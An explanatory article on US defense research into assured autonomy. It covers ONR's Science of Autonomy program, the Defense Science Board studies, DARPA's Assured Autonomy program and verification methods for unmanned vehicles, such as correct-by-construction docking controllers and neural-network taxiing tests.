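# The Office of Naval Research's Science of Autonomy Program and Other US Defense Research on Assured Autonomy

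## Research categories and the Defense Science Board studies of 2012 and 2016

Assured autonomy is the effort to build machines that carry out tasks by themselves, within limits set by people, and to gather enough evidence to justify relying on them. For the US military, these machines include unmanned aircraft, boats, submarines and ground vehicles, along with software that plans missions or sorts intelligence. The Office of Naval Research (ONR) funds basic and early applied research on them through its Science of Autonomy program. Several other defense offices have worked on the same machines, with separate funding and different research questions.

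ONR, founded in 1946, pays for science and technology for the Navy and Marine Corps, much of it at universities. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) funds risky projects for the whole Department of Defense, usually for a few years at a time, and runs no laboratories of its own. The service laboratories, such as the Air Force Research Laboratory, the Army Research Laboratory and ONR's own Naval Research Laboratory, employ government scientists and also award contracts. The Office of the Secretary of Defense, the civilian staff above these organizations, sets policy and tries to coordinate the services.

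### Budget categories and the vocabulary of assurance

Congress funds most of this work as research, development, test and evaluation, and the Department of Defense divides the money by type of work. Code 6.1 is basic research. The *DoD Financial Management Regulation* (2008) defined it as systematic study of the fundamental aspects of phenomena "without specific applications towards processes or products in mind." Code 6.2, applied research, is systematic study of the means to meet a recognized and specific need. Code 6.3, advanced technology development, covers building components and subsystems and integrating them into prototypes for field experiments or simulated trials. A theorem about when a swarm of simple robots settles into formation would count as 6.1. A method for checking the collision-avoidance software of unmanned boats would be 6.2, and installing that checker on a prototype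 and testing it at sea would be 6.3. The department calls the three categories together its science and technology budget (Congressional Research Service, 2020).

Assurance spans several of these categories. Research on how to test a machine can fall under 6.1 or 6.2, but 6.6, management support, funds test ranges, according to the definitions reprinted in the National Academies' *U.S. Army Futures Command Research Program Realignment* (2022). So the scientist who studies how to check an autonomous system and the official who runs its trials will often depend on different accounts and answer to different people.

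If the specification for an unmanned boat requires it to stay 200 meters from other vessels, verification means checking that the software keeps that distance. Validation means checking that 200 meters is a sensible distance in the harbor where the Navy intends to use the boat. Engineers usually abbreviate the two as V&V. Test and evaluation (T&E) means running the boat in trials, first for its developers and then under realistic operating conditions, and judging the results. The purpose of all this work is assurance, which means confidence, justified by evidence, that the boat will behave safely and correctly. Trials can supply only some of that evidence for a boat that chooses its own course.

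### Why testing alone falls short

*DoD Autonomy Roadmap* (Bornstein, 2015) listed four hard problems of testing. Jon Bornstein prepared the briefing for the department's Autonomy Community of Interest, which he led and which coordinated autonomy research across the services and agencies.

His first problem is state-space explosion, meaning that the number of situations a system may face grows far faster than anyone can test. Suppose the boat's next move depends on 20 independent yes-or-no conditions, such as whether the radar works, whether the satellite navigation signal is good, and whether another vessel is within a mile. These conditions can combine in 2^20, or 1,048,576, ways. Testing every combination at one trial a minute, day and night, would take almost two years. Ten more conditions would multiply the number of combinations by 1,024, and testing them all would take about two thousand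 years. Testers can skip some combinations when they know which conditions affect one another, but with complicated decision software they often don't know that.

Unpredictable environments make testing harder still, because even a complete run through the list would cover only the conditions that somebody thought to include. Emergent behavior is another problem. Two boats may each pass every trial alone but give way to each other indefinitely when they meet in a narrow channel, and nothing in either boat's test record would show this.

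Bornstein's remaining problem is the handoff between human and machine. In *Autonomous Horizons*, a set of briefing slides, Air Force chief scientist Greg Zacharias gave an example that shows why the handoff is hard to test part by part. An operator is right 90 percent of the time, a machine is right 85 percent of the time, and their errors are independent. If either one can save the situation, the pair succeeds in 98.5 percent of cases. If both have to be right, the figure falls to 76.5 percent. Separate tests of the operator and the machine would not distinguish the two cases. Zacharias also cited the crash of a China Airlines Airbus A300 at Nagoya, Japan, where the autopilot kept flying a programmed go-around while the crew tried to stay on the glide slope for landing. The aircraft pitched up and stalled.

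Trials still find faults, and no one in this field proposes abandoning them. But a claim about untested situations needs support from mathematical proofs about the design, from simulation, or from run-time assurance, in which a monitor watches the system in operation and switches to a trusted backup before the system leaves safe limits.

### The 2012 study

The Defense Science Board is a committee that gives the secretary of defense independent advice. In 2012 it published the findings of a task force on autonomy in *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (Defense Science Board, 2012). The task force's co-chairs, Murphy and Shields (2012), listed its twelve members in their briefing, *Task Force on the Role of Autonomy in the DoD Systems*. The main finding was that the military used too little autonomy.

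The task force found that the services made inconsistent use of ordinary autonomous functions that already worked, such as automatic takeoff and landing, navigation between waypoints, path planning, and automatic return to base after a loss of communications. Two soldiers flew each small drone, one steering and the other watching raw video, when software that could run on a laptop would have let one part-time operator handle several aircraft. The task force blamed poor design, weak coordination of research across the services, and the rush to get unmanned systems to Iraq and Afghanistan before anyone had worked out training or concepts of operation. It also blamed commanders' and operators' lack of trust that the autonomous functions would work as intended in all situations.

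The task force wrote that it was "not uncommon" for 170 people to support a single combat air patrol, and that only 5 percent of the data that Predator drones collected reached the soldier on foot. It relied on briefings and site visits and did not show how these figures were calculated, so they are better read as illustrations than as measurements.

The task force most sharply criticized "levels of autonomy," the scales that run from full human control to full machine control. Thomas Sheridan, an engineer who studied how people supervise remote machines, had devised such levels to describe who was doing what at a given moment in a mission. Program offices had come to treat them as successive development milestones. The task force objected that a mission consists of many functions running at once, each with its own division of labor. An aircraft that holds its course unaided while a person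 picks every target is at two levels at once. Programs that used the levels as milestones tended to buy machine functions and neglect the joint performance of people and machines, which led to brittle designs and extra staff to cover the gaps. This use of the levels also fed fears of machines beyond anyone's control, although in the task force's view there are "no fully autonomous systems just as there are no fully autonomous soldiers."

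This argument is convincing against using levels as a development plan, but less so against using them to describe systems, as Sheridan intended. Policymakers also still needed categories of some kind. Directive 3000.09, issued in November 2012, sorts weapons by the human operator's role.

In place of levels the Defense Science Board proposed a framework with three views of any design.

- The cognitive echelon view sets out who uses the autonomy, from the vehicle operator through the section leader to the mission commander, and which decisions each of them hands to a computer.
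- The mission timeline view sets out when it applies, since the division of labor at takeoff may not suit the middle of a mission or its end.
- The trade-space view sets out what the designers give up, under five headings: optimal performance against resilience, efficiency against thoroughness, centralized against distributed control, local against global views of the situation, and short-term against long-term goals.

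The first of the five trade-offs matters most for assurance. An algorithm is optimal only for situations that its designers have modeled well, and tuning a system closely to those situations can leave it brittle in others. The task force therefore wanted measures of brittleness that engineers could apply early in development and again in testing, but it did not supply any. Designers can draw good questions from the framework, but testers could not use it to pass or fail a vehicle.

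The task force reported that no unmanned, autonomous system had formally completed operational T&E before its release to the field, because the military had put prototypes into service in the wars first. Existing test methods also did not suit these systems. Testers were used to running a script, measuring the response and comparing it with a written requirement. Test ranges confined a vehicle to an area calculated from its scripted path, but a vehicle that chooses its own route will routinely stray from a script. When a vehicle strayed, range staff often aborted the test and in many cases damaged or destroyed the vehicle by triggering its termination system. Ranges had some success with a more flexible approach, based on calculated risk, for long-range missiles, but that approach requires a good model of how the system being tested will behave, and no such model existed for autonomous systems.

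The task force asked the assistant secretary for research and engineering to build a coordinated science and technology program with the services, with T&E as one of its four points of emphasis. It separately asked the under secretary for acquisition, technology and logistics to set up research on test technology. The topics included how to define test cases when no one can list all the conditions, how to measure whether a system will work with its supervisor as intended, and how to show users the basis of its decisions. The members often used the phrase "basic research" when discussing machine learning and natural language, but not in their recommendations on testing, which they treated as a matter of developing technology and improving ranges. Their chapter on technology does mention one problem that looks like basic research on assurance, the lack of tools to predict whether a swarm would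 show the right emergent behavior or what would happen if its surroundings changed radically.

### The Autonomy Community of Interest

The Community of Interest took up the first of these requests. According to Zacharias's slides, the 2012 study's four points of emphasis drove the Community's four technical areas. The areas closely match those points. A pair of researchers from the services and agencies led each area.

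| Emphasis in the 2012 study | Community's technical area | Where the co-leads worked |
|---|---|---|
| Natural user interfaces and trusted human-system collaboration | Human/autonomous system interaction and collaboration | Naval Research Laboratory; Air Force Research Laboratory |
| Perception and situational awareness | Machine perception, reasoning and intelligence | Army tank and automotive research center; Air Force Research Laboratory |
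| Large-scale teaming of manned and unmanned systems | Scalable teaming of autonomous systems | Army Research Laboratory; Naval Undersea Warfare Center |
| Test and evaluation | Test, evaluation, validation and verification | Defense Threat Reduction Agency; Air Force Research Laboratory |

The task force had asked only for T&E in the last area. The Community added V&V, which shifted the work from testing toward design. Bornstein listed five goals for the area. The first was tools for writing requirements precise enough to check, and the second was design methods that leave traceable evidence at each step. The third was to accumulate evidence from early research through operational testing, so that testers would not start from nothing each time. The fourth was monitors that could predict bad behavior while a system was running and recover from it. The fifth was reusable assurance cases, which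 are structured arguments, with supporting evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

These were goals. Bornstein acknowledged that verification and validation capability suited to autonomy was limited, and that simulation and testing were not yet connected. He put the Navy's Science of Autonomy program under teaming, not testing.

The portfolio came to $149 million in the president's budget for fiscal 2015. Since the Community existed to coordinate and report, that sum is best understood as a tally of plans by the services, DARPA and other defense components. It probably omits some work, because other communities of interest also had autonomy projects in their portfolios.

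One small, unusual study under the testing area examined whether the department could license an autonomous system much as it qualifies a human operator, by documenting the "pedigree" of a learning algorithm and certifying it task by task. Bornstein reported no plans to continue the work, but the last item on his list of enduring gaps was the problem the study had addressed, how to assess the safety and performance of systems that learn and change their behavior over time.

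### The 2016 study

The Defense Science Board's *Summer Study on Autonomy*, which began in November 2014 and appeared in June 2016, made a distinction between automated and autonomous systems that the earlier task force had not made. An automated system follows fixed rules with no deviation, while an autonomous one must be able to compose and choose among courses of action for itself. By that standard, some of the underused functions identified in 2012, such as returning to base when the radio link fails, may hardly count as autonomy, and the systems that concerned the Board in 2016 were harder to assure.

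Trust was one obstacle among several in the 2012 study and became the central subject in 2016. The Board divided trust into two requirements for designers. They must build a system to be trustworthy for its missions. They must also build it so that people or other machines can readily tell, after deployment, whether it is working reliably and within its "envelope of competence," the range of conditions it can handle, and can intervene if it is not. The second requirement implies that no evidence gathered before deployment will be enough.

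The study describes fairly concrete obstacles. A machine may sense the world differently from its human teammates and reason in ways they never would. It may be unable to detect that a sensor has failed, that an enemy is feeding it false navigation signals, or that conditions have moved outside its design assumptions. To address these problems, the Board asked for systems that let people observe their present state, anticipate their next actions, correct or stop their behavior, and reconstruct their decisions afterward from a permanent record. It also warned that both too much trust and too little lead people to misuse a system.

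The envelope is an attractive idea, but a system can report that it has left its envelope only if it has some representation of where the edge lies. The dangerous cases are likely to be those its designers failed to represent. The Board recognized part of this problem, writing that operational boundaries depend on the situation, may evolve, and may violate the original design assumptions. It called for models, tools and datasets to deal with the problem, which left most of the research still to do.

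The Board proposed large-scale simulation to deal with state-space explosion in testing. Engineers would run thousands of random but realistic cases, measure performance statistically against the required standard, and then use real-world trials at the extremes to check that the simulation matches the machine's behavior. The Board reported that Israeli Aerospace Industries had used an open robotics simulator called Gazebo in this way. The method depends on an accurate model, and the Board complained that some defense programs built models early but did not update them as the design changed. Its Recommendation 5 therefore called for one consistent modeling strategy across a system's life, from comparing early designs to training operators. The Board also described putting a simulator on the robot to try out each incoming command and check the outcome against a set of rules before the robot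 acts.

The largest change since 2012 concerns systems that learn. The earlier task force treated machine learning mainly as an opportunity the military was missing. It wanted proven techniques moved into fielded vehicles, and its concerns were practical, such as the cost of labeling training data and false alarms from software that looks for unusual events. Its chapter on testing covered machines that respond unpredictably, but not machines that change after they are tested.

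In 2016 the Board wrote that software that learns is hard to test because testers have no single, known correct answer to compare its output against, and because its behavior depends on the sequence of inputs it has received. The boat's 20 conditions have 1,048,576 combinations, but if its behavior depends on conditions at just two successive moments, there are about 1.1 trillion possible histories. A certificate issued at the end of development, which the 2012 task force had wanted new technology to support, would start to become outdated on the first day of use.

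Recommendations 3 and 4 therefore called for continual testing. Developers would release core functions early, test in increments, roll the software back when users found its behavior unacceptable, and keep verifying it after fielding. The Board objected that the department's strict separation of developmental from operational testing hindered this approach. It proposed practicing the approach in logistics, because experts can readily judge a supply plan. That is a sensible first step, though many combat decisions can't wait for an expert's judgment.

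The Board offered only a starting point for deciding when a learning system is ready for use. It suggested that because people also learn, and the military trusts them, the military might qualify machines in a similar way. This was similar to the licensing idea that the Community of Interest had looked into and had no plans to pursue. The Board wrote that research was needed on both how to make this decision and how to test for emergent behavior. It addressed the corresponding recommendations to the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, the office for developmental testing and the department's wider test community, none of which sponsored basic research.

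## The Navy's Science of Autonomy program and the 2013 joint laboratory pilot

ONR already had a basic research program on autonomy when the Defense Science Board made these recommendations, and assurance is now one of the program's subjects. According to *Science of Autonomy*, ONR's public description of the program, it funds methods that are mathematically rigorous or rest on general scientific principles. It does not pay for new vehicles, sensors or communications hardware. A method should be useful on more than one type of vehicle, but it must also address naval problems, such as long deployments with few staff or slow, noisy and intermittent communication links.

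Marc Steinberg, the program officer, works in Code 351 of the Office of Naval Research (ONR). ONR places the program in its naval air warfare and weapons department, although the research also covers boats, submarines and ground vehicles. Researchers apply under a broad agency announcement, N0001425SB001, which invites them to propose their own projects instead of bidding on a fixed specification. The announcement is open to universities, companies and researchers worldwide, according to Grantable's *FY25 Long Range Broad Agency Announcement (BAA) for Navy and Marine Corps*. Applicants submit white papers, which are short first proposals, through the government website FedConnect, and full proposals for grants through Grants.gov.

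ONR funds artificial intelligence separately from Science of Autonomy. Stack (2019), then ONR's portfolio manager for autonomy, explained in *Autonomy & Autonomous Unmanned Systems* that Science of Autonomy deals with physical systems that have to cope with surprise and change at sea, and that artificial intelligence is one of several tools for building them, along with control theory, biology and game theory. A guarantee about such a system therefore has to cover the vehicle's hull and the surrounding water as well as the software.

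The program's basic research part has five challenges:

- teams of dissimilar vehicles that organize themselves and keep working after losses
- learning, reasoning and decision-making in uncertain surroundings, including on missions that outlast the information they started with
- collaboration between people and machines, including new ways to divide the work
- perception and control that produce fast, good-enough decisions from limited information
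- verification and safe autonomy in complex, uncertain naval environments

ONR devotes one line to verification and names no preferred approach, while it describes each of the other challenges at some length. The challenge on learning and reasoning also raises an assurance problem, because ONR wants methods for missions long enough to run into failures that engineers did not foresee. In the usual analysis, engineers list the ways each part can fail and trace the consequences, but a boat that spends six months at sea has plenty of time to develop a failure they did not list.

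Assurance has a much larger role in the program's separate early applied part, where the Office of Naval Research wants to know how far results from "simple laboratory experiments" extend to the scale and complexity of naval operations. It asks for systematic methods to design, analyze, verify, validate and test the techniques now coming out of basic research, including machine learning and decentralized control, and for studies comparing the strengths and weaknesses of new methods. One program officer is thus responsible both for finding methods and for the first serious attempts to check them. That should make it easier to pass results along, although the applied part stops well short of operational trials.

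### Origins and cost

The Navy's budget documents show when the program's name appeared but not what the program cost. The basic research budget that the Navy (2009) issued in May 2009 does not list the program under vehicles, where it later appeared. The Navy's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2010), issued the following February, added "Science of Autonomy" as a heading from fiscal 2011. The Navy explained that the heading identified efforts already under way.

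Neither that document nor the Navy's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2019) gives a separate dollar figure for the program. Both include it in a budget line for air, ground and sea vehicles, for which the Navy requested $56.5 million in fiscal 2011 and again in fiscal 2020. By fiscal 2020, the line's eight headings also included corrosion control, ship power systems and jet engines. Science of Autonomy could therefore have drawn at most $56.5 million from the line in either year, and probably drew much less. Any money for the early applied part would come from a different budget category.

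The request in the 2019 document was $470.0 million for all of Defense Research Sciences, the Navy account that contains this line. HigherGov's *Defense Research Sciences* lists a request of $511.2 million for the account in fiscal 2026.

### From teaming to verification

ONR seems to have added verification to the program's basic research challenges only after September 2019. The Navy's budget documents of 2010 and 2019 describe the program in terms of the other four subjects, as Bornstein did in 2015. In September 2019, Stack also left verification out of his four areas for Science of Autonomy and listed "V&V for both safety & mission competence" under applied work, as a direction for future research.

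The Naval Research Advisory Committee's *How Autonomy Can Transform Naval Operations* (2012) had already recommended new protocols and better facilities for testing and "trust building." Its panel had consulted more than 80 experts, including Steinberg. The panel treated trust as a largely organizational matter. It wanted sailors involved from the design stage, because they might otherwise refuse to use a system designed without them.

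Some of the program's earlier research was relevant to assurance, though it was not labeled that way, because proving what a group of vehicles will do provides evidence for assurance. Bornstein classified the program under teaming, but he wrote that teaming needed field tests to prove robustness and rigorous methods for predicting behavior, which the 2012 task force had found lacking for swarms.

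Bornstein listed recent accomplishments of the program. Researchers had developed ways for several robots to exploit ocean currents and improve ocean forecasts. Others had used control theory and game theory to study the role of information in coordinating a group, run experiments in which people directed large numbers of vehicles, and worked on learning from earlier missions. At Princeton University, Naomi Leonard and Iain Couzin studied how fish move and make decisions together, to inspire experiments with groups of unmanned underwater vehicles.

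A fish in a school responds to its neighbors without seeing the whole school, and engineers can give vehicles similar local rules. Suppose three underwater vehicles traveling in a line at 10, 20 and 60 meters must agree on a depth, and each can communicate only with the vehicle next to it. In every round, each vehicle moves to the average of its own depth and the depths it receives. After one round they are at 15, 30 and 40 meters, and after two they are at 22.5, 28.3 and 35. The gap between the shallowest and the deepest halves each time, from 50 meters to 25 to 12.5, and the group settles at about 28.6 meters. Engineers can prove that the three vehicles will reach agreement from any starting depths, without testing each case.

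The theorem assumes that messages get through and that every vehicle follows the rule. If the link between the second and third vehicles fails permanently, the group never agrees. If the third vehicle gets stuck at 60 meters but keeps transmitting, the other two will head for 60 meters, even if the seabed beneath them is at 50. The theorem's guarantee therefore depends on assumptions that still have to be checked in the water.

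### A guarantee for docking

In *Symbolic Control for Autonomous Docking of Marine Surface Vessels*, Dietrich, Gezer and colleagues (2025) argued that many docking methods rely on rules of thumb, so nobody can verify their safety in advance. They sought a more ambitious guarantee by building a controller that is "correct by construction," meaning that the procedure for designing it also produces the proof that it is safe. Their work is cited here as an example of the type of research that ONR's verification challenge calls for, not as evidence of what the program has funded.

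The controller has two layers. The upper layer chooses the vessel's forward, sideways and turning speeds. The lower layer is an ordinary feedback loop that adjusts the vessel's motion until it matches those speeds. The safety argument depends on a finite abstraction, which replaces the vessel's infinitely many possible positions with a limited number of cells. For each cell and each command, a computer works out every cell the vessel might reach next. It then discards any command that could lead to a collision.

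In a one-dimensional example, a boat has to wait near a pier without touching it, and its computer divides the distance to the pier into cells 1 meter long. In each step the boat can stay put, move 1 or 2 meters toward the pier, or back up 1 meter. The designers assume that wind and current push it at most half a meter per step.

From the cell 3 to 4 meters from the pier, a command to move 2 meters closer leaves the boat 0.5 to 2.5 meters away, so the computer keeps that command. From the cell 2 to 3 meters away, the same command could make the boat hit the pier, so the computer discards it. In the cell next to the pier, only reversing is safe.

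If the boat had no reverse gear, no command would be safe in the cell next to the pier, so the computer would mark that cell as forbidden. The next cell out would then fail too, because a boat trying to stay there could drift into the forbidden one. The computer would rule out each cell in turn until none was left. That result is correct, because a steady current would eventually carry such a boat into the pier. The method can therefore show that a design is unworkable before anyone puts a boat in the water.

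The number of cells is the main practical difficulty. A basin 20 meters square, divided into cells half a meter wide with headings in steps of 10 degrees, has 1,600 positions and 36 headings, or 57,600 cells. If the computer also had to track three speeds, each with 20 possible values, there would be 460.8 million cells. Leaving the speeds to a separate feedback loop avoids most of that growth, but the guarantee then depends on how well the loop controls them.

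Dietrich and colleagues state the central condition, that the abstraction must cover everything the real vessel can do. *Digital-physical testbed for ship autonomy studies in the Marine Cybernetics Laboratory basin* (2025) reports that they tested the controller on a scale model in a laboratory basin and that the trials demonstrated the safety guarantees. It would be more exact to say that the trials supported the proof's assumptions. The proof establishes what follows if the vessel behaves as modeled, and the trials are evidence that the scale model did so in the basin.

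The guarantee could fail at sea in several ways. In the example above, a passing ship's wake might push the boat 1.2 meters toward the pier in one step, so a boat 10 centimeters from the pier would hit it even while reversing at full power. A heavily loaded vessel might take too long to reach the speeds the upper layer requests, or a position sensor might be wrong by more than the designers allowed for. Larger safety margins help, but in a narrow berth they may leave no safe commands. The early applied part of ONR's program covers questions like these about whether laboratory results hold in naval conditions.

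Another approach is to check the assumptions during the voyage. *Digital-physical testbed for ship autonomy studies in the Marine Cybernetics Laboratory basin* also describes a run-time monitor by Krasowski and colleagues (2025). They wrote a navigation requirement in signal temporal logic, a formal language for describing how measurements change over time. For example, a rule that a boat must stay at least 200 meters from other vessels for the next minute is converted to a margin, the smallest predicted distance minus 200 meters. If the boat is predicted to pass another vessel at 230 meters, the margin is 30 meters. If that prediction could be off by 40 meters, the worst-case margin is minus 10 meters, and the monitor should raise an alarm.

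Krasowski and colleagues' monitor accounts for this kind of uncertainty with "probably approximately correct" forecasts, whose error stays within a stated bound with a stated probability. This guarantee is weaker than the docking proof but perhaps more useful among other vessels, whose movements nobody can list in advance. The work that Krasowski and colleagues describe is so far in simulation.

It is unclear how much research like this ONR will fund. In a new science and technology strategy, the Office of Naval Research (2026) made "modeling and simulation, testing, and verification and validation" one of six research areas under AI and autonomy. It also intends to concentrate on problems that nobody else will solve, and to drop projects that do not fit. ONR will define such problems broadly in basic research and more narrowly in applied research. An applied project on docking might not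 qualify, because ferries and cargo ships have to dock too. A method for assuring a vessel that spends months alone under enemy jamming would be more likely to qualify.

### The 2013 pilot

The Autonomy Research Pilot Initiative was meant to get government scientists from different services to build autonomous systems together. In *Cost-saving Pilot Programs to Support Warfighter Autonomy*, an article for the Department of Defense's press service, Cronk (2013) reported that the department chose seven projects from more than 50 proposals and expected to spend about $45 million on them over three years. That is a little over $2 million per project per year. Al Shaffer, the acting assistant secretary for research and engineering, said the department had challenged its in-house researchers to propose the topics, partly to motivate younger staff during budget cuts.

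Each of the seven projects involved the Army Research Laboratory and at least one other organization. The table combines the aims that Cronk listed with the progress that Bornstein reported in March 2015.

| Project | Aim | Progress by March 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiting Priming Effects in Autonomous Cognitive Systems | Machine perception that people can relate to their own | Better separation of objects in 3D scenes; the team expected an 8 percent gain in recognition rates |
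| A Privileged Sensing Network | Sensing people's condition to integrate them better with machines | Early methods for estimating changes in an operator's trust |
| Autonomy for Adaptive Collaborative Sensing | Sensor platforms that find and track targets | Initial simulations and live tests; a demonstration with three small aircraft was still to come |
| Autonomous Squad Member | A ground robot that perceives and reasons | Early software for choosing new goals |
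| Realizing Autonomy via Intelligent Adaptive Hybrid Control | An interface for directing drones by "calling a play" or steering manually | A virtual laboratory with a common testbed for four organizations |
| Autonomy for Air Combat Missions | Management of teams of unmanned aircraft | A mathematical treatment of interception for use in defensive tactics |
| Autonomous Collective Defeat of Hard and Deeply Buried Targets | Small aircraft that search a cave as a team | None reported |

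Department spokeswoman Jennifer Elzea told Cronk the projects were at the "fundamental cutting edge of the science of autonomy." In budget terms, they look more like applied research. Bornstein put them at about 3 to 5 on the technology readiness scale, which runs from 1 to 9. At level 3, researchers have shown in the laboratory that an idea can work, and at level 5, they have tested its components together in fairly realistic conditions. Officials also expected the pilot to give the department enough intellectual property to build a prototype or let industry produce the systems.

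Elzea said that none of the projects involved research on autonomous weapons. The two project titles that mention combat and buried targets are compatible with that statement, since an aircraft can search a cave or help a pilot evade an attack without choosing anything to shoot at. But the distinction could be hard to maintain later, because software that finds and tracks targets would also be useful in a weapon.

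Bornstein assigned the projects to the other three technical areas and none to testing and verification. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency and the Air Force Research Laboratory, whose staff led the testing area, both worked on the cave project, but its stated purpose was to develop algorithms for teams of small aircraft. The interim results closest to assurance come from the Privileged Sensing project, in which researchers estimated an operator's trust from decisions and physiological signals. Such an estimate could show that an operator trusts a machine too much, but only if someone has separately established how reliable the machine is. The projects still had about a year to run, and later work may have added evidence of that kind.

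The Army Research Laboratory worked with the Naval Research Laboratory and its artificial intelligence center on the Autonomous Squad Member project. The team wanted a ground robot that could interpret and reason about its surroundings as part of a group of soldiers. A conventional robot receives a goal, makes a plan and follows it, and may replan when something blocks the way. The team was working on a system it called Goal-Directed Autonomy, which lets the robot replace its goal when it meets an unanticipated situation.

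Software of this type generally predicts what should happen as the plan unfolds and compares the prediction with sensor data. When the two disagree, it looks for an explanation, proposes goals that fit the explanation and chooses among them. For example, if the robot is carrying water to a meeting point behind a squad, it predicts that the soldiers will keep walking. If they drop to the ground instead, it might infer that they are under fire, give up on the meeting point and look for cover. If they had only stopped to rest, this error would take the water away from them.

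This makes verification harder. A tester can check whether the robot reaches the meeting point safely, but that result is of little use if the robot may decide to go elsewhere. The tester also needs to know which goals the robot can adopt and whether its reasons for adopting them are sound. One possible safeguard is to limit the robot to an approved list of goals and verify its behavior for each, though it could still choose the wrong goal for the situation.

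The team also developed and tested what it called transparency concepts, which were ways to help soldiers understand the robot's intent, performance, plans and reasoning. The Defense Science Board asked for much the same thing in 2016. The value of this information depends on what the soldiers are doing. If the robot chose a bad goal in 1 of every 20 surprises and the soldiers caught 9 out of 10 of those errors, 1 surprise in 200 would end with an uncaught error. If they caught only half because they were being shot at, it would be 1 in 40. The progress Bornstein reported for the project did not include how often the robot chose bad goals or how often soldiers caught them.

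## Assurance methods from DARPA, the Air Force and the Army

On August 16, 2017, DARPA announced its Assured Autonomy program, about a year after the Defense Science Board had called for continual checks on systems, even after fielding. The announcement (DARPA 2017) cited the Board's study and argued that trials alone could not show a driverless vehicle to be as safe as a human driver. Serious accidents are so rare that the comparison could take millions of physical trials over decades. In *Assured Autonomy*, the program's manager, Sandeep Neema (2017), gave prospective researchers a RAND Corporation estimate that it would take 11 billion miles of driving, 500 years and $6 billion.

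Engineers have traditionally followed a safety standard during development and then tested the product for compliance. According to DARPA's public program page, *Assured Autonomy*, this is not enough because the standards mostly cover systems with a human operator and assume that a system stops learning once it is deployed. The Board's 2016 study also stressed how hard it is to test systems that keep learning.

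DARPA's alternative was "continual assurance." Engineers make a provisional judgment at design time that a system is safe and works correctly, then keep checking and updating that judgment as the system and its surroundings change. The program focused on learning-enabled components, the parts of a system whose behavior comes from training data, such as a neural network that finds obstacles in camera images.

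Neema divided the work into four technical areas: tools for design and verification, monitors for use in operation, assurance cases that change with the evidence, and vehicles on which to try everything out. The contractors who supplied the vehicles could not also win contracts for the other three areas, so the methods would face a test platform that their inventors did not control. The program had three phases, of 18, 15 and 15 months. Neema gave these targets as illustrations:

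| Target | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantities describing the system's state | 20 | 40 | 100 |
| Learning-enabled components | 1–2 | 2–4 | 4–6 |
| Computing overhead of monitoring | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Items of conditional evidence in the assurance case | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Physical trials needed, relative to current practice | 1/10 | 1/100 | 1/1,000 |

Neema estimated that current practice uses 10,000 to 100,000 physical trials, so meeting the last target would mean using only 10 to 100. Nearly all the confidence in a system would then have to come from models, proofs and simulation.

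DARPA's *RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2019) lists the program under applied research (6.2), with $15.7 million in fiscal 2018, $17.5 million in 2019 and a request for $25.6 million in 2020. The 2020 request was almost half the size of the Navy's basic research line for vehicles, which included Science of Autonomy. The budget category is a poor guide to the difficulty of the work, since Vanderbilt University's *Assurance-based Learning-enabled Cyber-Physical Systems (ALC)* describes the university's part of the program as both fundamental research and tool building.

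### From design to operation

The Vanderbilt project is an example of how the steps are combined. Its researchers worked with a University of Pennsylvania team and with Northrop Grumman, which led the evaluation on an undersea vehicle.

At design time, the Vanderbilt researchers try to prove mathematically that if a neural network's inputs stay within certain bounds, its outputs will too. For example, they might show that when no sonar reading is off by more than 5 percent, the network's estimate of the distance to a pipeline is off by at most a meter. The proof covers every combination of readings within those bounds, which no set of trials could do, but it doesn't cover readings outside them.

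While the system runs, an assurance monitor checks whether the network is receiving data like its training data. Vanderbilt's monitors use a statistical method called inductive conformal prediction. Suppose engineers set aside 99 ordinary sonar images and score how much each one differs from the training data. If only one of the 99 scores at least as high as a new image, the new image is among the most unusual 2 in 100, and a monitor with a 5 percent threshold raises an alarm. The threshold limits false alarms to about 5 percent of ordinary images, but it does not limit how often the monitor misses a dangerous image, because an image can look ordinary and still cause the network to make an error.

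The last step is to update the assurance case. The proof about sonar readings supports the claim that the vehicle will keep its distance, but only while the readings stay within bounds. Neema called this conditional evidence. When a monitor detects that a condition no longer holds, the software should withdraw the claims that depend on it. The vehicle might then slow down or surface, if engineers have separately shown that those actions are safe.

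DARPA's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020) reported that in Phase 1 the undersea vehicle inspected seafloor structures without a map, in much less time than before. This result mostly demonstrates a capability, and the announcement gives no rate of missed hazards or false alarms.

### The taxiing aircraft

The aircraft work offers much better evidence. Boeing built an experimental system called TaxiNet, in which a neural network uses images from a camera on the right wing to estimate the aircraft's distance from the runway centerline and its heading angle. A conventional, handwritten controller then steers. Boeing required the aircraft to stay within 1.5 meters of the centerline.

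In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) searched for conditions that would make the taxiing system fail. Boeing gave the Berkeley researchers the network without telling them which images it was trained on, so they did not know where to look for gaps. They used VerifAI, a toolkit that generates test conditions from a formal description and runs them in a flight simulator. The conditions varied the time of day, the clouds, the rain, and the aircraft's starting position and angle. Because the aircraft could start up to 8 meters off the centerline, it had the first 10 seconds of each 30-second run to get within 1.5 meters of the line, and then had to stay there.

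The aircraft met this requirement in only 55.2 percent of more than 4,000 random runs, and it left the runway in 9.1 percent. The researchers repeated the failed runs using the true position and angle instead of the network's estimates, and the controller succeeded every time, so the network was responsible for all the failures.

Some causes were easy to guess, such as dim light in the early morning and an intersection where another runway hid the markings. But performance was also erratic on clear afternoons. The researchers noticed that the aircraft's own shadow moved across the image at those times. When they turned off shadows in the simulator, the fluctuations disappeared.

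They then retrained the network, keeping the size of the training set the same.

| Version of the network | Runs that met the requirement | Runs that left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| Retrained on randomly chosen conditions | 82% | 3.9% |
| Retrained on evenly spread conditions | 83% | 0.6% |
| Retrained with more images from the start of the runway and the intersection | 86% | 0.5% |

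The last version did better at the intersection but worse than the other retrained versions on the rest of the runway. In another experiment, adding intersection images to an existing training set reduced the success rate from 82 to 73 percent. Fixing a known failure can evidently cause new ones, so each retrained network needs a full set of tests.

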